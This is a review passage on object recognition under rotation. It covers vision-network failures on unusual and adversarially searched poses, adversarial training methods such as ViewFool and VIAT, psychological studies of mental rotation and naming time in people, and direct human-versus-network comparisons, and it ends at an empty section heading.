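*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features of images with those of their rotated copies. Similarity in CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the image-processing part of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, fell as the rotation angle grew, most steeply in DINOv2. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 on segmentation, which is labelling each region of a picture. Rotating the photographs by 90 degrees reduced the overlap between predicted and correct regions from 0.76 to 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1.

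The DINO models look much better when the camera moves around an object. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), another segmentation test, DINOv3 did best and DINOv2 second, while SigLIP 2 did substantially worse. So a model that tolerates new viewpoints doesn't necessarily tolerate in-plane rotation. These results don't measure naming accuracy, because a classifier can still find the right label if the features that matter for that label stay the same.

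### Views where a small turn changes the features

Michalkiewicz and colleagues used the change in a network's features between neighbouring views to find difficult views without first choosing which angles count as unusual. For a view v, they define the instability of a network f as

ins(v) = (1/|N(v)|) Σ d(f(v), f(u)), summed over all views u in N(v)

Here N(v) is the set of neighbouring views, |N(v)| is their number, and f(v) is the list of features the network produces for the view. The distance d is cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of features point in the same direction. If a view has two neighbours at distances of 0.02 and 0.04, its instability is their average, 0.03. The researchers call a view unstable if its instability exceeds a threshold, set so that only the top 3 per cent of views qualified.

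They applied the formula to CO3D and to renderings of 8,200 household products in 103 categories, each shown from 72 angles around the object. The table gives CLIP's percentage accuracy for stable views and for the two kinds of unstable view: accidental views and views that were presumably rare in training.

| Test | Stable | Rare | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered products, top-5 | 68.7 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
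| Rendered products, top-1 | 40.2 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| Rendered products, linear probe | 89.6 | 74.0 | 63.2 |
| CO3D videos, top-1 | 78.6 | 68.5 | 48.4 |

Five random guesses among 103 categories would include the right one 4.9 per cent of the time, so 3.0 per cent is slightly worse than guessing. CLIP's features must have led it to wrong categories. But they still contained useful information, because a linear probe trained on the features of other products classified 63 per cent of the accidental views correctly. The probe may have learned, for example, that a thin strip in this catalogue is usually wall art.

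The comparison mixes the effects of viewpoint and category, because flat products such as paintings have more accidental views than tables do. A view can also be stable without being recognized correctly. If a network called an upside-down mug a bell from every nearby angle, the view would count as stable. CLIP's top five answers did not include the correct one for almost a third of the stable views.

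Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognize unstable views from the features of a single image. It was right for 82 to 97 per cent of the rendered products, depending on the network, and for 72 to 77 per cent of the CO3D images. A robot warned of an unstable view could look again from another angle before acting.

### Which errors a person would share

People would probably make some of the same errors. The best Noisy Student network confused the hammerhead with a tiger shark in poses that hid its hammer-shaped head. A jeep seen from below could be almost any car, and the painting is similarly hard to identify edge-on. Even mistaking a mattress for a closed laptop is understandable on a blank background with nothing to indicate size.

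Other errors look more like a failure to cope with rotation. The same network named a forklift correctly in all 100 poses in one test, but mistook a cannon turned by 90 degrees for a harp or a guillotine, and a tank for a shield. Abbas and Deny judged that a person would probably avoid the cannon error. They made these judgements by looking at the pictures themselves when they already knew the answers, which can make an object seem easier to recognize than it is for a first-time viewer.

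## Searching for poses that cause errors, and training on them

ObjectPose and PUG measure how often a network is right across a fixed set of angles, whereas a search looks for a pose in which it is wrong. If a network names a mug correctly in 95 of 100 allowed poses, its average accuracy on the mug is 95 per cent, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because that measure counts an object as correct only if the network names it correctly in every allowed pose.

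To search for poses that cause errors, a program picks a pose, renders the object in it, passes the picture to the network and records the score for the correct label. It repeats this with new poses, chosen either at random or by moving in a direction that should lower the score, until the network makes a mistake or the program has tried a set number of pictures. Researchers call the poses it finds adversarial, a term from attacks in which someone alters an image's pixels to make a network misclassify it.

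A search can miss poses that cause errors, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the measured one. Worst-case accuracy also depends on the range of allowed poses. If the range is wide enough, a program can always move the object so far away that nobody could name it.

### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept 30 that looked realistic and that Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, recognized with high confidence. Twenty were vehicles and the rest were things found in streets, such as a traffic light, an umbrella and a German shepherd. Inception-v3 correctly classified 83.2 per cent of upright views taken from all sides at three distances, slightly above its accuracy on ImageNet.

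The simplest method was random search. The program chose all six pose parameters at random and placed the object against a plain grey background, a million times per object under each of three lighting levels. Inception-v3 correctly classified 3.09 per cent of the pictures for the median object, 0.29 per cent for the jeep and 49.88 per cent for the umbrella.

Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often in the random search. Further random search reached the target label in 78 per cent of attempts, which is less surprising given that random search had already found all these labels once. A gradient method reached it in 92 per cent. This method nudges each pose parameter up and down, then moves the object in the direction that raises the target label's score. A second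 gradient method used a differentiable renderer, which calculates directly how the picture changes with the pose. It succeeded in only 32 per cent of attempts because its gradients were noisy, though its rendering set-up also differed slightly.

### What the 97 per cent figure measures

The 3.09 per cent result is better known in reverse, as the finding that networks misclassify 97 per cent of an object's poses. Although it comes from a search for errors, the figure is based on each object's average error over random poses, not its worst case. The median of these error rates across the 30 objects is 97 per cent, and the mean is about 93 per cent.

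The figure also reflects changes in the object's position and distance, not just rotation. The random distances spanned 28 units, whereas the upright test views were 4, 6 and 8 units from the camera. An object three times as far away fills about a ninth of the area. Only the object's centre had to stay inside the frame, so the edge of the picture could cut off part of a nearby object. Most of the correct answers came from the near end of the range.

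Another experiment gives some idea of how much distance mattered. Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one parameter at a time to a random value, keeping the other five fixed. The table gives medians across the objects.

| Parameter changed | Changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2 pixels |
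| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

Changing only the distance caused errors about as often as changing only the pitch or roll. Rotation alone was clearly a serious problem, but these percentages aren't its overall error rate, because every trial started from a pose the network had recognized.

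Balls provide a partial control, because rotation hardly changes their shape in the picture. In the same random search, Inception-v3 was wrong on only 4 or 5 per cent of the pictures of three soccer balls, so distance and position barely affected its accuracy on these balls. It was wrong on 47 per cent of the pictures of a volleyball and 48 per cent of those of a ping-pong ball, although many of the wrong labels, such as "golf ball", were reasonable. The effect of distance therefore seems to vary a lot between objects, and the experiments don't show how much of the 97 per cent comes from rotation.

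People might also fail on some of these pictures. The researchers showed that people can easily recognize many of the misclassified poses, but they didn't measure human accuracy on the random sample. They describe classifying an object in an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task.

The smallest rotations that caused errors were measured from random poses that the network had recognized correctly. Such poses were rare, so many of them were probably close to a failure already, and the results don't show that tipping an upright bus by 8 degrees makes it unrecognizable. On the other hand, the program tried only 100 random values per angle, or one every 3.6 degrees on average, so a finer search might have found smaller rotations.

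Alcorn and colleagues then tested whether other networks made errors on the same poses, using 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, was wrong on 99.9 per cent of them and ResNet-50 on 99.4 per cent. But AlexNet was also wrong on 99.67 per cent of random poses of these objects, so it would have appeared to share almost any set of errors. The test with YOLOv3, a detector trained on COCO, is more informative. On 13 objects, YOLOv3 was right for 81 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently recognized and 24.5 per cent of those it had misclassified. The networks therefore find some of the same poses difficult, but they usually give different wrong labels. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1 per cent of its errors and ResNet-50 in 27.7 per cent.

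### Small changes inside the training range

Networks may make these errors because their training photographs lack such poses. Alcorn and colleagues searched the ImageNet photographs of the same category for the nearest matches to some misclassified poses and found nothing similar. If missing views were the only cause, a network trained on every view should make few such errors.

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million images of objects in 11 categories. The camera could be in any direction from the object and roll to any angle, and every object had the same plain material. The training and test images covered the same range of views. ResNet18, a small classifier, got 75 per cent of the test images right, and ViT, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, got 58 per cent. The errors didn't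 cluster around any particular viewpoints, such as upside-down ones.

They then started from correctly classified images and searched for nearby camera settings that caused errors. In each of up to 15 rounds, their program tried several slight variations of the settings, kept those that most reduced the correct label's score, and used them to choose the next ones. It found an error for 71 per cent of ResNet18's images, with an average change of 1.83 per cent of the camera's range, and for 85 per cent of ViT's, with a change of 1.34 per cent. The search succeeded less often on two networks designed to tolerate shifts of the image, but it still found errors in 45 and 53 per cent of cases.

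Multiplying these figures gives a rough worst-case accuracy, the share of images for which a network is right throughout the searched neighbourhood. If ResNet18 is right on 75 per cent of images, and the search finds no error near 29 per cent of those, its worst-case accuracy is 0.75 × 0.29, or about 22 per cent. The same calculation gives about 9 per cent for ViT. Training on all viewpoints evidently doesn't make a network's answers stable between neighbouring viewpoints.

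However, these networks were far from accurate to begin with, and a network that is often wrong will misclassify many images close to the ones it gets right. Some of the plain shapes may also be ambiguous, especially when they are small or seen end-on. The search rates come from ten repeats of only 20 images each.

Madan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the complexity of the true boundary between categories. In a space with many dimensions, most examples lie near a boundary, but a finite training set contains few examples right beside it. They studied this using lists of random numbers instead of images. With enough training examples, networks stopped making nearby errors, but going from 20 to 100 numbers per example increased the number of training examples required almost a hundredfold. Adding 20,000 misclassified examples to a training set of 100,000 didn't help at all. Training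 on adversarial poses may also fail, but the evidence for this is weak because the researchers didn't repeat the retraining test with images.

### From photographs to a distribution of bad viewpoints

These searches need a three-dimensional model of the object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) replaced this model with a neural radiance field, or NeRF, which a computer can learn from photographs of one object taken from known camera positions. A NeRF is a small neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. The density is near zero in empty air and high inside a solid object.

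To calculate one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and samples points along it. The pixel's colour C is

C = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the colour at point i, αᵢ is the fraction of light that the material there blocks, and Tᵢ is the fraction that passes all the points in front of it. If the first point blocks 60 per cent of the light and the second blocks half of what reaches it, they contribute 60 and 20 per cent of their colours. Training adjusts the network until its pictures match the photographs. It can then render views that nobody photographed.

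A single bad viewpoint found this way might not fool the classifier in reality, because the NeRF's picture is imperfect and nobody can place a camera exactly. Dong and colleagues therefore searched for a probability distribution p over viewpoints, choosing the one that maximizes

average classification error score + λ × entropy of p

The entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Without this term, the search would settle on the single worst viewpoint. The weight λ, which was 0.01 in the main experiments, sets the importance of spread relative to causing errors. Calculating exact gradients through the renderer would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of memory for a 400-by-400-pixel image, so the program instead rendered 50 sample views at each of 100 steps, or 5,000 per object, and shifted the distribution towards those most likely to cause errors.

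The test used 100 downloaded 3D models, so the researchers could control the photographs. They limited the angles to keep the objects recognizable to people. One angle could vary over a full circle, the second over 140 degrees and the third over 60. The camera started 4 units away and could shift by at most 1 unit along any axis. On the views used to train the NeRFs, ResNet-50 was right 80.7 per cent of the time and ViT 79.3 per cent. The table shows how often, in per cent, each kind of search misled the two networks.

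| What could change | ResNet-50, random search | ResNet-50, ViewFool | ViT, random search | ViT, ViewFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 38 | 55 | 26 | 43 |
| Rotation | 52 | 84 | 46 | 79 |
| Both | 54 | 89 | 48 | 82 |

Rotation accounts for most of the effect here, and varying the position as well adds little. With random search over this narrower range, ResNet-50 was wrong about half the time, compared with 97 per cent in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment. The gap between the random and ViewFool columns shows how much a network's error rate can rise when someone chooses the viewpoint deliberately. ResNet-50 still misclassified 92 per cent of the objects when the original 3D models were rendered from the single worst viewpoint for rotation, so the errors weren't just due to flaws in the NeRFs.

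Dong and colleagues collected images from such viewpoints into a test set called ImageNet-V, and every type of classifier among the 40 they tested lost a lot of accuracy on it. Its successor, ImageNet-V+, is about ten times as large, with nearly 100,000 images of 1,000 objects in 100 categories. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-V+, and the best scored 29.37 per cent. An extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), reports that CLIP and other image-text models also do poorly on adversarial viewpoints.

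Scores on these sets fall between average and worst-case accuracy. The images are much harder than a random sample of views, but the worst viewpoint for one network may not be the worst for another. A new network could therefore do well on ImageNet-V+ and still misclassify the views found by a search run on that network.

### Training on the poses found

One remedy is adversarial training, which adds the poses that cause errors to the training set. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 confidently misclassified images of each of their 30 objects. On random poses of those objects, the network's median error fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent. On seven other objects from the same categories, the error fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 per cent.

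AlexNet had mostly learned to recognize the particular 3D models. The added images showed only one object per category, so the network could classify them without learning what different school buses have in common when seen from below. The images were also labelled with 30 new classes, and Alcorn and colleagues suspect that the network used the grey background to tell these images from ordinary photographs. The researchers expected more objects to help, but had no large collection of sufficiently realistic 3D models to test this.

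Ruan and colleagues built such a collection, with ten objects in each of 100 ImageNet categories, and held back one object per category for testing. Their method, VIAT (viewpoint-invariant adversarial training), alternates between finding viewpoints that cause the current network to make errors and training it on pictures from them. Because an object can have several separate regions of such viewpoints, the search uses a mixture of 15 bell-shaped distributions, whereas ViewFool used one. Each training step mixes these pictures with ordinary photographs, using one for every 32 photographs.

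Repeating a full search for every object throughout training would be very slow, so VIAT uses a faster kind of NeRF and, after the first round, updates the distribution for only one object per category in each round. Objects in a category can also share distributions, because their bad viewpoints may be similar, as they were for four sofas. Ruan and colleagues report that their search is 160 times faster than ViewFool. The published settings still imply roughly 10 million search renderings over the 60 rounds of training, and each object also needs its own NeRF.

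| | Alcorn and colleagues | VIAT, ResNet-50 | VIAT, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 30, one per category | 900, nine per category | 900, nine per category |
| Choice of training poses | One random search | Repeated search | Repeated search |
| Held-out objects | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Poses in the test | Random | Found by search | Found by search |
| Accuracy on held-out objects | 0.2% → 10.8% | 9.0% → 59.6% | 29.1% → 83.1% |
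| Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | 56.5% afterwards | 85.6% → 85.7% | 92.9% → 92.6% |

Neither method seems to have lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by much. AlexNet's 56.5 per cent is about its usual score on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, while the VIAT networks chose among only 100.

VIAT's gains on new objects are much larger than AlexNet's, even though VIAT was tested on poses found by a search and AlexNet on random poses. But the two tests differ in more than the training method. VIAT used more objects and better networks, and its poses stayed within ViewFool's limited range of angles and distances, while AlexNet had to recognize fully tumbled and distant objects. It is unclear from this comparison which of these differences mattered most.

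One comparison in the VIAT study partly separates the effect of the search from the effect of training on more views. When Ruan and colleagues trained on random views of the same objects, without searching for ones that cause errors, accuracy on the viewpoints found by search rose to 33.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and 67.3 per cent for ViT. Random views therefore produced about half of ResNet-50's gain and 70 per cent of ViT's. The search added the rest but required considerable computation.

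On ImageNet-V+, ViT trained with VIAT scored 75.49 per cent, compared with 29.37 per cent for the best ordinary classifier. This comparison is too favourable to VIAT because the network had probably trained on most of the objects in the test. ImageNet-V+ has the same numbers of objects and categories as VIAT's own collection.

Any result from a search also leaves open whether a better search would find more errors. Ruan and colleagues address this with ViewRS, which replaces a network's answer for one view with its average answer over random nearby views. If the most likely label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the averaged answer cannot change within a distance

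r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where σ is the spread of the random views and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, r is 1.28σ. In practice, a program estimates the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence. It also covers the NeRF's renderings, not photographs of the object.

On photographs, VIAT's gains were small. ResNet-50 improved from 35.9 to 37.4 per cent on ObjectNet and from 64.7 to 66.0 per cent on CO3D. On five categories in Objectron, a set of videos filmed around everyday objects, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. The gains may be small because these tests measure average accuracy, which would show little of an improvement confined to the worst viewpoints, or because the test images differ from the training renderings in lighting, clutter and the objects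 themselves. A search over viewpoints of real, held-out objects would distinguish between these explanations. Omniview-Tuning, a later method for image-text models, trains them to produce similar features for many views of the same object.

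## How people recognize rotated objects

People make few mistakes when they name everyday objects, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how hard a rotated object is to recognize. Psychologists have mostly measured response time instead. Someone who names a mug correctly in every pose may still take longer when it is upside down, and how the delay changes with the angle gives clues to how recognition works.

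### Comparing rotated block figures

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults pairs of line drawings and asked whether the two figures had the same shape. Each figure looked like an arm made of ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the figures had the same shape and differed by a rotation of 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, one figure was a rotated mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Participants couldn't answer by looking for one distinctive part, because mirror images have the same parts.

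Each participant judged 1,600 pairs of drawings. They took about 1 second to recognize a matching pair in the same orientation, and the time rose linearly with the difference in orientation, reaching 4 to 6 seconds at 180 degrees. This is a rate of roughly 60 degrees per second. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the plane of the picture, although they change a drawing in more complicated ways. Only 3.2 per cent of the answers were wrong.

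The participants said they imagined turning one figure until it lined up with the other. Most psychologists have accepted this explanation, known as mental rotation. Gardony et al. (2013) note that it depends on the claim that manipulating a mental image involves the same kind of processes as movement.

Response times that rise in a straight line with angle could have causes other than mental rotation, but Tarr and Pinker (1989), in *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition*, review stronger evidence from Cooper, Metzler and Shepard. When people knew in advance which character would appear and at what angle, they needed longer to prepare for larger angles, but then answered about equally fast at all of them. In another test, people imagined a shape turning, and a real one appeared at the angle their image should have reached. Their response time hardly depended on that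 angle. Both results would be expected if the imagined shape passes through the angles in between.

These tasks all required people to tell a shape from its mirror image. People usually don't need to do this to name an object, since a mug is called a mug whether its handle points left or right.

### Naming rotated drawings

In *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, Jolicoeur (1985) asked 16 students to name colour drawings of 36 objects. Each object appeared once in each of six blocks of trials, at a different in-plane orientation each time, and the six orientations were 60 degrees apart. In the first block, upside-down objects took 129 milliseconds longer to name than upright ones.

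The effect was larger with 72 black-and-white drawings and 12 new students. In their first block, the students took 280 milliseconds longer to name objects rotated 120 degrees than upright ones. They named upside-down objects faster than expected from this trend, perhaps because some objects, such as a television, look much the same either way up.

Rotation affected how long people took to name objects but hardly changed their accuracy. In the black-and-white experiment, error rates were between 2.5 and 3.9 per cent at every angle and didn't rise and fall with naming time.

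This hidden effort can lead to errors when viewing time is limited. In 1984, Jolicoeur and Landau showed people letters and digits very briefly, covering each one with a pattern immediately afterwards. Errors increased steadily with the angle of rotation. They estimated that just 15 milliseconds more viewing time would have removed the errors at all angles up to 180 degrees. Viewing time therefore matters when researchers compare people's accuracy with a network's.

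### What one look at an object changes

In another of Jolicoeur's experiments, 36 students named one set of objects for five blocks and a different set in the sixth. The effect of rotation shrank with practice on the first set but returned to its original size for the new objects. The students had evidently learned something about those particular drawings rather than a general skill of recognizing rotated objects. People were slower to name kinds of object that were unfamiliar in everyday life, but rotation delayed naming by about the same amount for familiar and unfamiliar kinds.

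Most of the improvement comes between the first and second time a person sees an object, so if experimenters show someone the same mug at ten angles, only the first picture tests recognition of an unfamiliar view of that mug.

Practice with upright pictures can also reduce the effect of rotation. Jolicoeur and Milliken had people name some objects only upright and others at several angles, all in one mixed series, and both kinds of practice later reduced the effect equally. But the effect doesn't shrink when every picture in the practice series is upright, so the surrounding pictures also influence what people learn. Experimenters can avoid practice effects by showing each person each object only once and giving different people different angles, or they can analyse the first presentations separately, as Jolicoeur did.

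### Canonical views and foreshortening

Palmer, Rosch and Chase's 1981 experiments on canonical views extended the question to rotation in depth. According to *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996), participants rated 12 photographs of each of 15 objects. In a later experiment, Palmer's team timed how quickly people named each object from its best view, its worst view and two in between. People named the objects faster from better views.

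People choosing from only 12 photographs might have rejected a good angle because of some detail in the picture. Blanz and colleagues instead let 64 people turn three-dimensional models freely on a screen and choose a view for a brochure. For familiar objects, the chosen views formed a few clear clusters, mostly at an oblique angle. Unfamiliar shapes had no overall favourite view, but people still avoided accidental views and views that hid parts.

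Frequent exposure cannot fully explain why some views are easier to recognize. Edelman and Bülthoff found in 1992 that people who had been shown unfamiliar objects turning through a wide range of views still recognized some of these views faster than others. The differences shrank in a second session.

Lawson and Humphreys, in *View-specific effects of depth rotation and foreshortening on the initial recognition*, found that foreshortened views are also hard to name at first. But after people had named just one foreshortened view of an object, they named another foreshortened view of it at least as fast as a more typical view.

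*The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming* (Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur, 2000) tested both kinds of rotation together and found no interaction between them. For example, if turning a picture adds 100 milliseconds to naming time and foreshortening adds 150 (invented numbers), the two together add about 250. A simple explanation is that they slow different steps of recognition, though the times alone don't show what those steps are.

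### Practice with new shapes

Jolicoeur's results don't show what people learn with practice. They might form a description of an object that works at any angle, or they might store a separate view for each angle they have seen. Either would be specific to that object, so the failure to transfer to new objects is consistent with both. Tarr and Pinker instead tested whether practice transfers to new angles.

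The researchers designed letter-like characters with similar strokes in different arrangements, so that no single stroke identified a character. Each character had a small foot marking its bottom. In one condition, 12 people learned to name three characters, called Kip, Kef and Kor, and practised with them at 0, 105 and 210 degrees clockwise from upright. By the end of practice, they had seen each character 96 times at each angle and named it almost equally fast at all three. The researchers then added 21 new angles.

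People were slower again at the new angles, and the delay generally grew with the distance from the nearest practised angle. This suggests that they had stored the three practised views and mentally turned each new image to match one of them, since a learned description that works at any angle would not easily explain the delay. The exception was between 60 and 120 degrees, where the times rose steadily, as if people were turning the characters all the way back to upright and ignoring the practised view at 105 degrees. Tarr and Pinker had no clear explanation for this.

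The table compares how much time each degree of rotation added in these experiments. The figures for Jolicoeur's drawings come from dividing the time differences he reported by the angle.

| Experiment | Task | Extra time per degree |
|---|---|---|
| Shepard and Metzler, block figures | Matching | About 17 ms |
| Jolicoeur, colour drawings, first block, up to 120° | Naming | 0.9 ms |
| Jolicoeur, black-and-white drawings, first block, up to 120° | Naming | 2.3 ms |
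| Tarr and Pinker, new characters, first block | Naming | 2.6 ms |
| The same characters after 12 blocks | Naming | 0.5 ms |
| The same characters at new angles, first 96 trials | Naming | 4.0 ms from the nearest practised angle |

The block figures took several times longer per degree than the characters, so if people use mental rotation in all these tasks, its speed must depend heavily on the shapes or the task.

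Tarr and Pinker also found that people named mirror images of the practised characters equally slowly at every angle. This doesn't rule out mental rotation. A flat character's mirror image, however far it has turned in the plane, can always be matched to the original by flipping it 180 degrees about some line in the plane. If people imagined this flip, they would rotate the character by the same amount every time, so they could take equally long at every angle.

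### Why slower naming does not prove mental rotation

Jolicoeur compared naming with a task that is widely thought to require mental rotation. Twelve students saw rotated drawings and decided whether each object would face left or right if it were upright. For rotations up to 120 degrees, their response times rose about as steeply as naming times for the same objects. He concluded that people may use mental rotation to name an object the first time they see its picture.

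But other processes could produce the same slope. People might first have to find the object's top, and take longer when it is far from the top of the picture. Or they might have stronger memories of upright objects because they see them more often. In a 1981 model by Hinton, units that compensate for orientation respond most readily near upright, so recognition is slower at other angles even though the model involves no mental rotation.

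Corballis and colleagues suggested another possibility, that people recognize characters at any angle and only occasionally rotate them to check the answer. If they did this on one trial in four, and rotation took 2.4 milliseconds per degree, their average time would still rise linearly, by 0.6 milliseconds per degree.

Telling people where an object's top is doesn't reduce the effect of rotation on naming, so searching for the top is probably not the main cause. Perceived turning motion, for example from an aftereffect, speeds up or slows down decisions about which way an object faces, depending on the motion's direction, as one would expect if people were turning an image in their minds. But it doesn't affect naming time. This is better evidence against mental rotation in naming than the matching slopes are for it, because the motion interferes with the mental turning itself.

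### Parts and stored views

Theories of recognition mostly explain these results in one of two ways. Structural accounts hold that people recover an object's parts and the relations between them. In Marr and Nishihara's 1978 version, the visual system describes the parts relative to the object's own main axis, such as its longest one. The axis turns with the object, so the description stays the same. People may still need more time to find the axis when it points towards them. But Jolicoeur observes that this doesn't explain why in-plane rotation slows naming, since a drawing's long axis is equally visible at every in-plane angle.

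Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognize objects by their parts, which are simple volumes called geons, such as cylinders, bricks and cones. A mug is a cylinder with a curved cylinder on its side, and a bucket has the curved cylinder on top. People can identify geons from properties that stay the same from most viewpoints, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. In his account, two or three geons in the right arrangement are enough for quick recognition, even if the object is unfamiliar, partly hidden or rotated in depth. In-plane rotation could still slow people down because it changes how the geons are arranged. For example, when a bucket is laid on its side, its handle is at the side instead of on top.

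View-based accounts hold that people store what an object looks like from particular viewpoints. Tarr and Pinker's version adds a transformation, such as mental rotation, which brings a new image into line with a stored view. Bülthoff and Edelman favoured interpolation, in which people compare the image with several stored views at once. In a common mathematical form of this idea, the evidence for an object is

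Σ wᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

where dᵢ is the difference between the image and stored view i, wᵢ is that view's weight, and σ sets how quickly the evidence fades with difference. Suppose someone has stored two views 60 degrees apart, and each gives 0.4 units of evidence for an image 30 degrees away. An image halfway between them gets 0.8 units. An image 30 degrees outside the pair gets little more than 0.4, because the other view is 90 degrees away. Interpolation therefore predicts better recognition between familiar views than beyond them. In experiments with unfamiliar computer-generated objects, Bülthoff and Edelman found that people's errors fitted this theory better than theories based on full three-dimensional models.

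### Which objects favour each account

Studies of whether viewpoint affects recognition got different results partly because they used different objects. Tjan and Legge (1998) list the evidence in *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*. Biederman and colleagues found that viewpoint made no difference with line drawings of new objects built from geons. Other researchers found that it did matter with new two-dimensional characters, bent wires, blobs, synthetic animals, faces and some man-made objects. Bent wires have few distinctive parts, whereas a cone attached to a brick is easy to tell from a cylinder attached to a brick.

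In 1993, Biederman and Gerhardstein used this difference to predict that people would recognize objects equally well from different viewpoints under three conditions: each object divides into geons, no two objects in the test have the same arrangement of geons, and both views of an object show the same arrangement. They thought some of the viewpoint effects in other experiments came from processes outside normal object recognition.

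Tarr and Bülthoff replied in 1995 that these conditions leave out much of what people use vision for, such as telling apart two faces or two similar cars. Biederman (2001), in *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects*, argues that descriptions of parts can also separate very similar members of a category. For instance, two cars with similar bodies could differ in the shape of a small part.

Hayward and Tarr (1997), in *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition*, designed an experiment to meet all three conditions, but people still became slower and less accurate at both matching and naming as the difference between the studied and tested viewpoints grew. Biederman and Bar (2000) replied that these effects were modest, and that some views were nearly accidental or made it hard to separate the small part from the large one.

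This reply is plausible, but it makes the structural account harder to test. Researchers could blame almost any delay on a part that was hard to see, unless they measure its visibility separately. The view-based account is also hard to test, because researchers can explain the absence of a delay by assuming that people had already stored enough views.

Jolicoeur and Milliken found that naming an object upright helped people as much as naming it at several angles. This is hard to explain if practice only adds new views to memory, as a purely view-based account holds. People may have learned a distinctive feature, such as a zebra's stripes, that they could recognize at any angle. Tarr and Pinker's characters had no such features, which may be why the benefits of practicing with them were specific to particular angles.

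Hybrid accounts hold that people use both viewpoint-dependent and viewpoint-independent information. Tarr and Pinker suggested in 1990 that people can form descriptions independent of viewpoint, but only of how parts are arranged along one dimension, such as from top to bottom. *Viewer-Centered and Object-Centered Representations in the Recognition of Naturalistic Line Drawings* (1991) reports support for this idea with drawings of familiar objects. In Hummel's hybrid account, people need attention to work out an object's parts and their relations, but not to match the object to a familiar view. *Priming of plane-rotated objects depends on attention and view familiarity* (Thoma, Davidoff and Hummel, 2007) studied priming, the benefit that seeing one picture gives to recognizing a later one, and found that it depended on both factors when objects were rotated in-plane.

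## Humans and networks tested on the same rotated images

People's response times show that recognizing rotated objects takes more effort. An ordinary image classifier has no comparable measure because it does the same amount of computation on every picture, so researchers can compare accuracy instead. To make the task hard enough for people, several studies have shown them the pictures only briefly, then given networks the same images.

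### Flashed and unlimited views of 51 objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2025). They rendered 51 three-dimensional models, each from a different ImageNet category, without a background. Each object had to have a clear upright pose and look different from different angles, which ruled out pens and balls. EfficientNet, the Noisy Student network that had done best on ObjectPose, also had to name each object correctly when it was upright.

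The researchers then rendered each object in 180 random rotations and ran EfficientNet on every image. For each object, they kept one rotated image that EfficientNet named correctly and one that it misnamed. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six of the objects, so the final set had 147 images: 51 upright, 51 rotated and correctly named, and 45 rotated and misnamed.

The task was to choose between two labels, one correct and one wrong. If EfficientNet had misnamed the object in that pose, the wrong label was the one it had given. Otherwise, the wrong label was usually EfficientNet's second choice. A vision network's answer was whichever of the two labels it scored higher.

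Twenty-four people took part, all students in Finland. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering coloured checkerboard, called a mask, immediately followed each picture for half a second to interrupt further processing of it. Then the two labels appeared. Nobody saw the same object in two poses. In a second session, people saw the same pictures with no mask and no time limit, and took 2 seconds on average to answer.

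| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With unlimited time, rotation had no measurable effect on people's accuracy. The networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points, and the best network, SWAG, scored only 70.1 per cent on rotated objects.

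Guessing gets half the answers right in this test, so accuracy overstates how often an observer recognized the object. If an observer guesses at random whenever it fails to recognize an object, an accuracy of a means it recognized a share of 2a − 1. By this formula, the networks recognized 34 per cent of the rotated objects, and people recognized 40 per cent at 40 milliseconds, 77 per cent at 150 and 98 per cent with unlimited time. The formula is less reliable for the networks, because they may have been biased towards the same wrong labels as EfficientNet rather than guessing at random.

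### Whether the design favoured people

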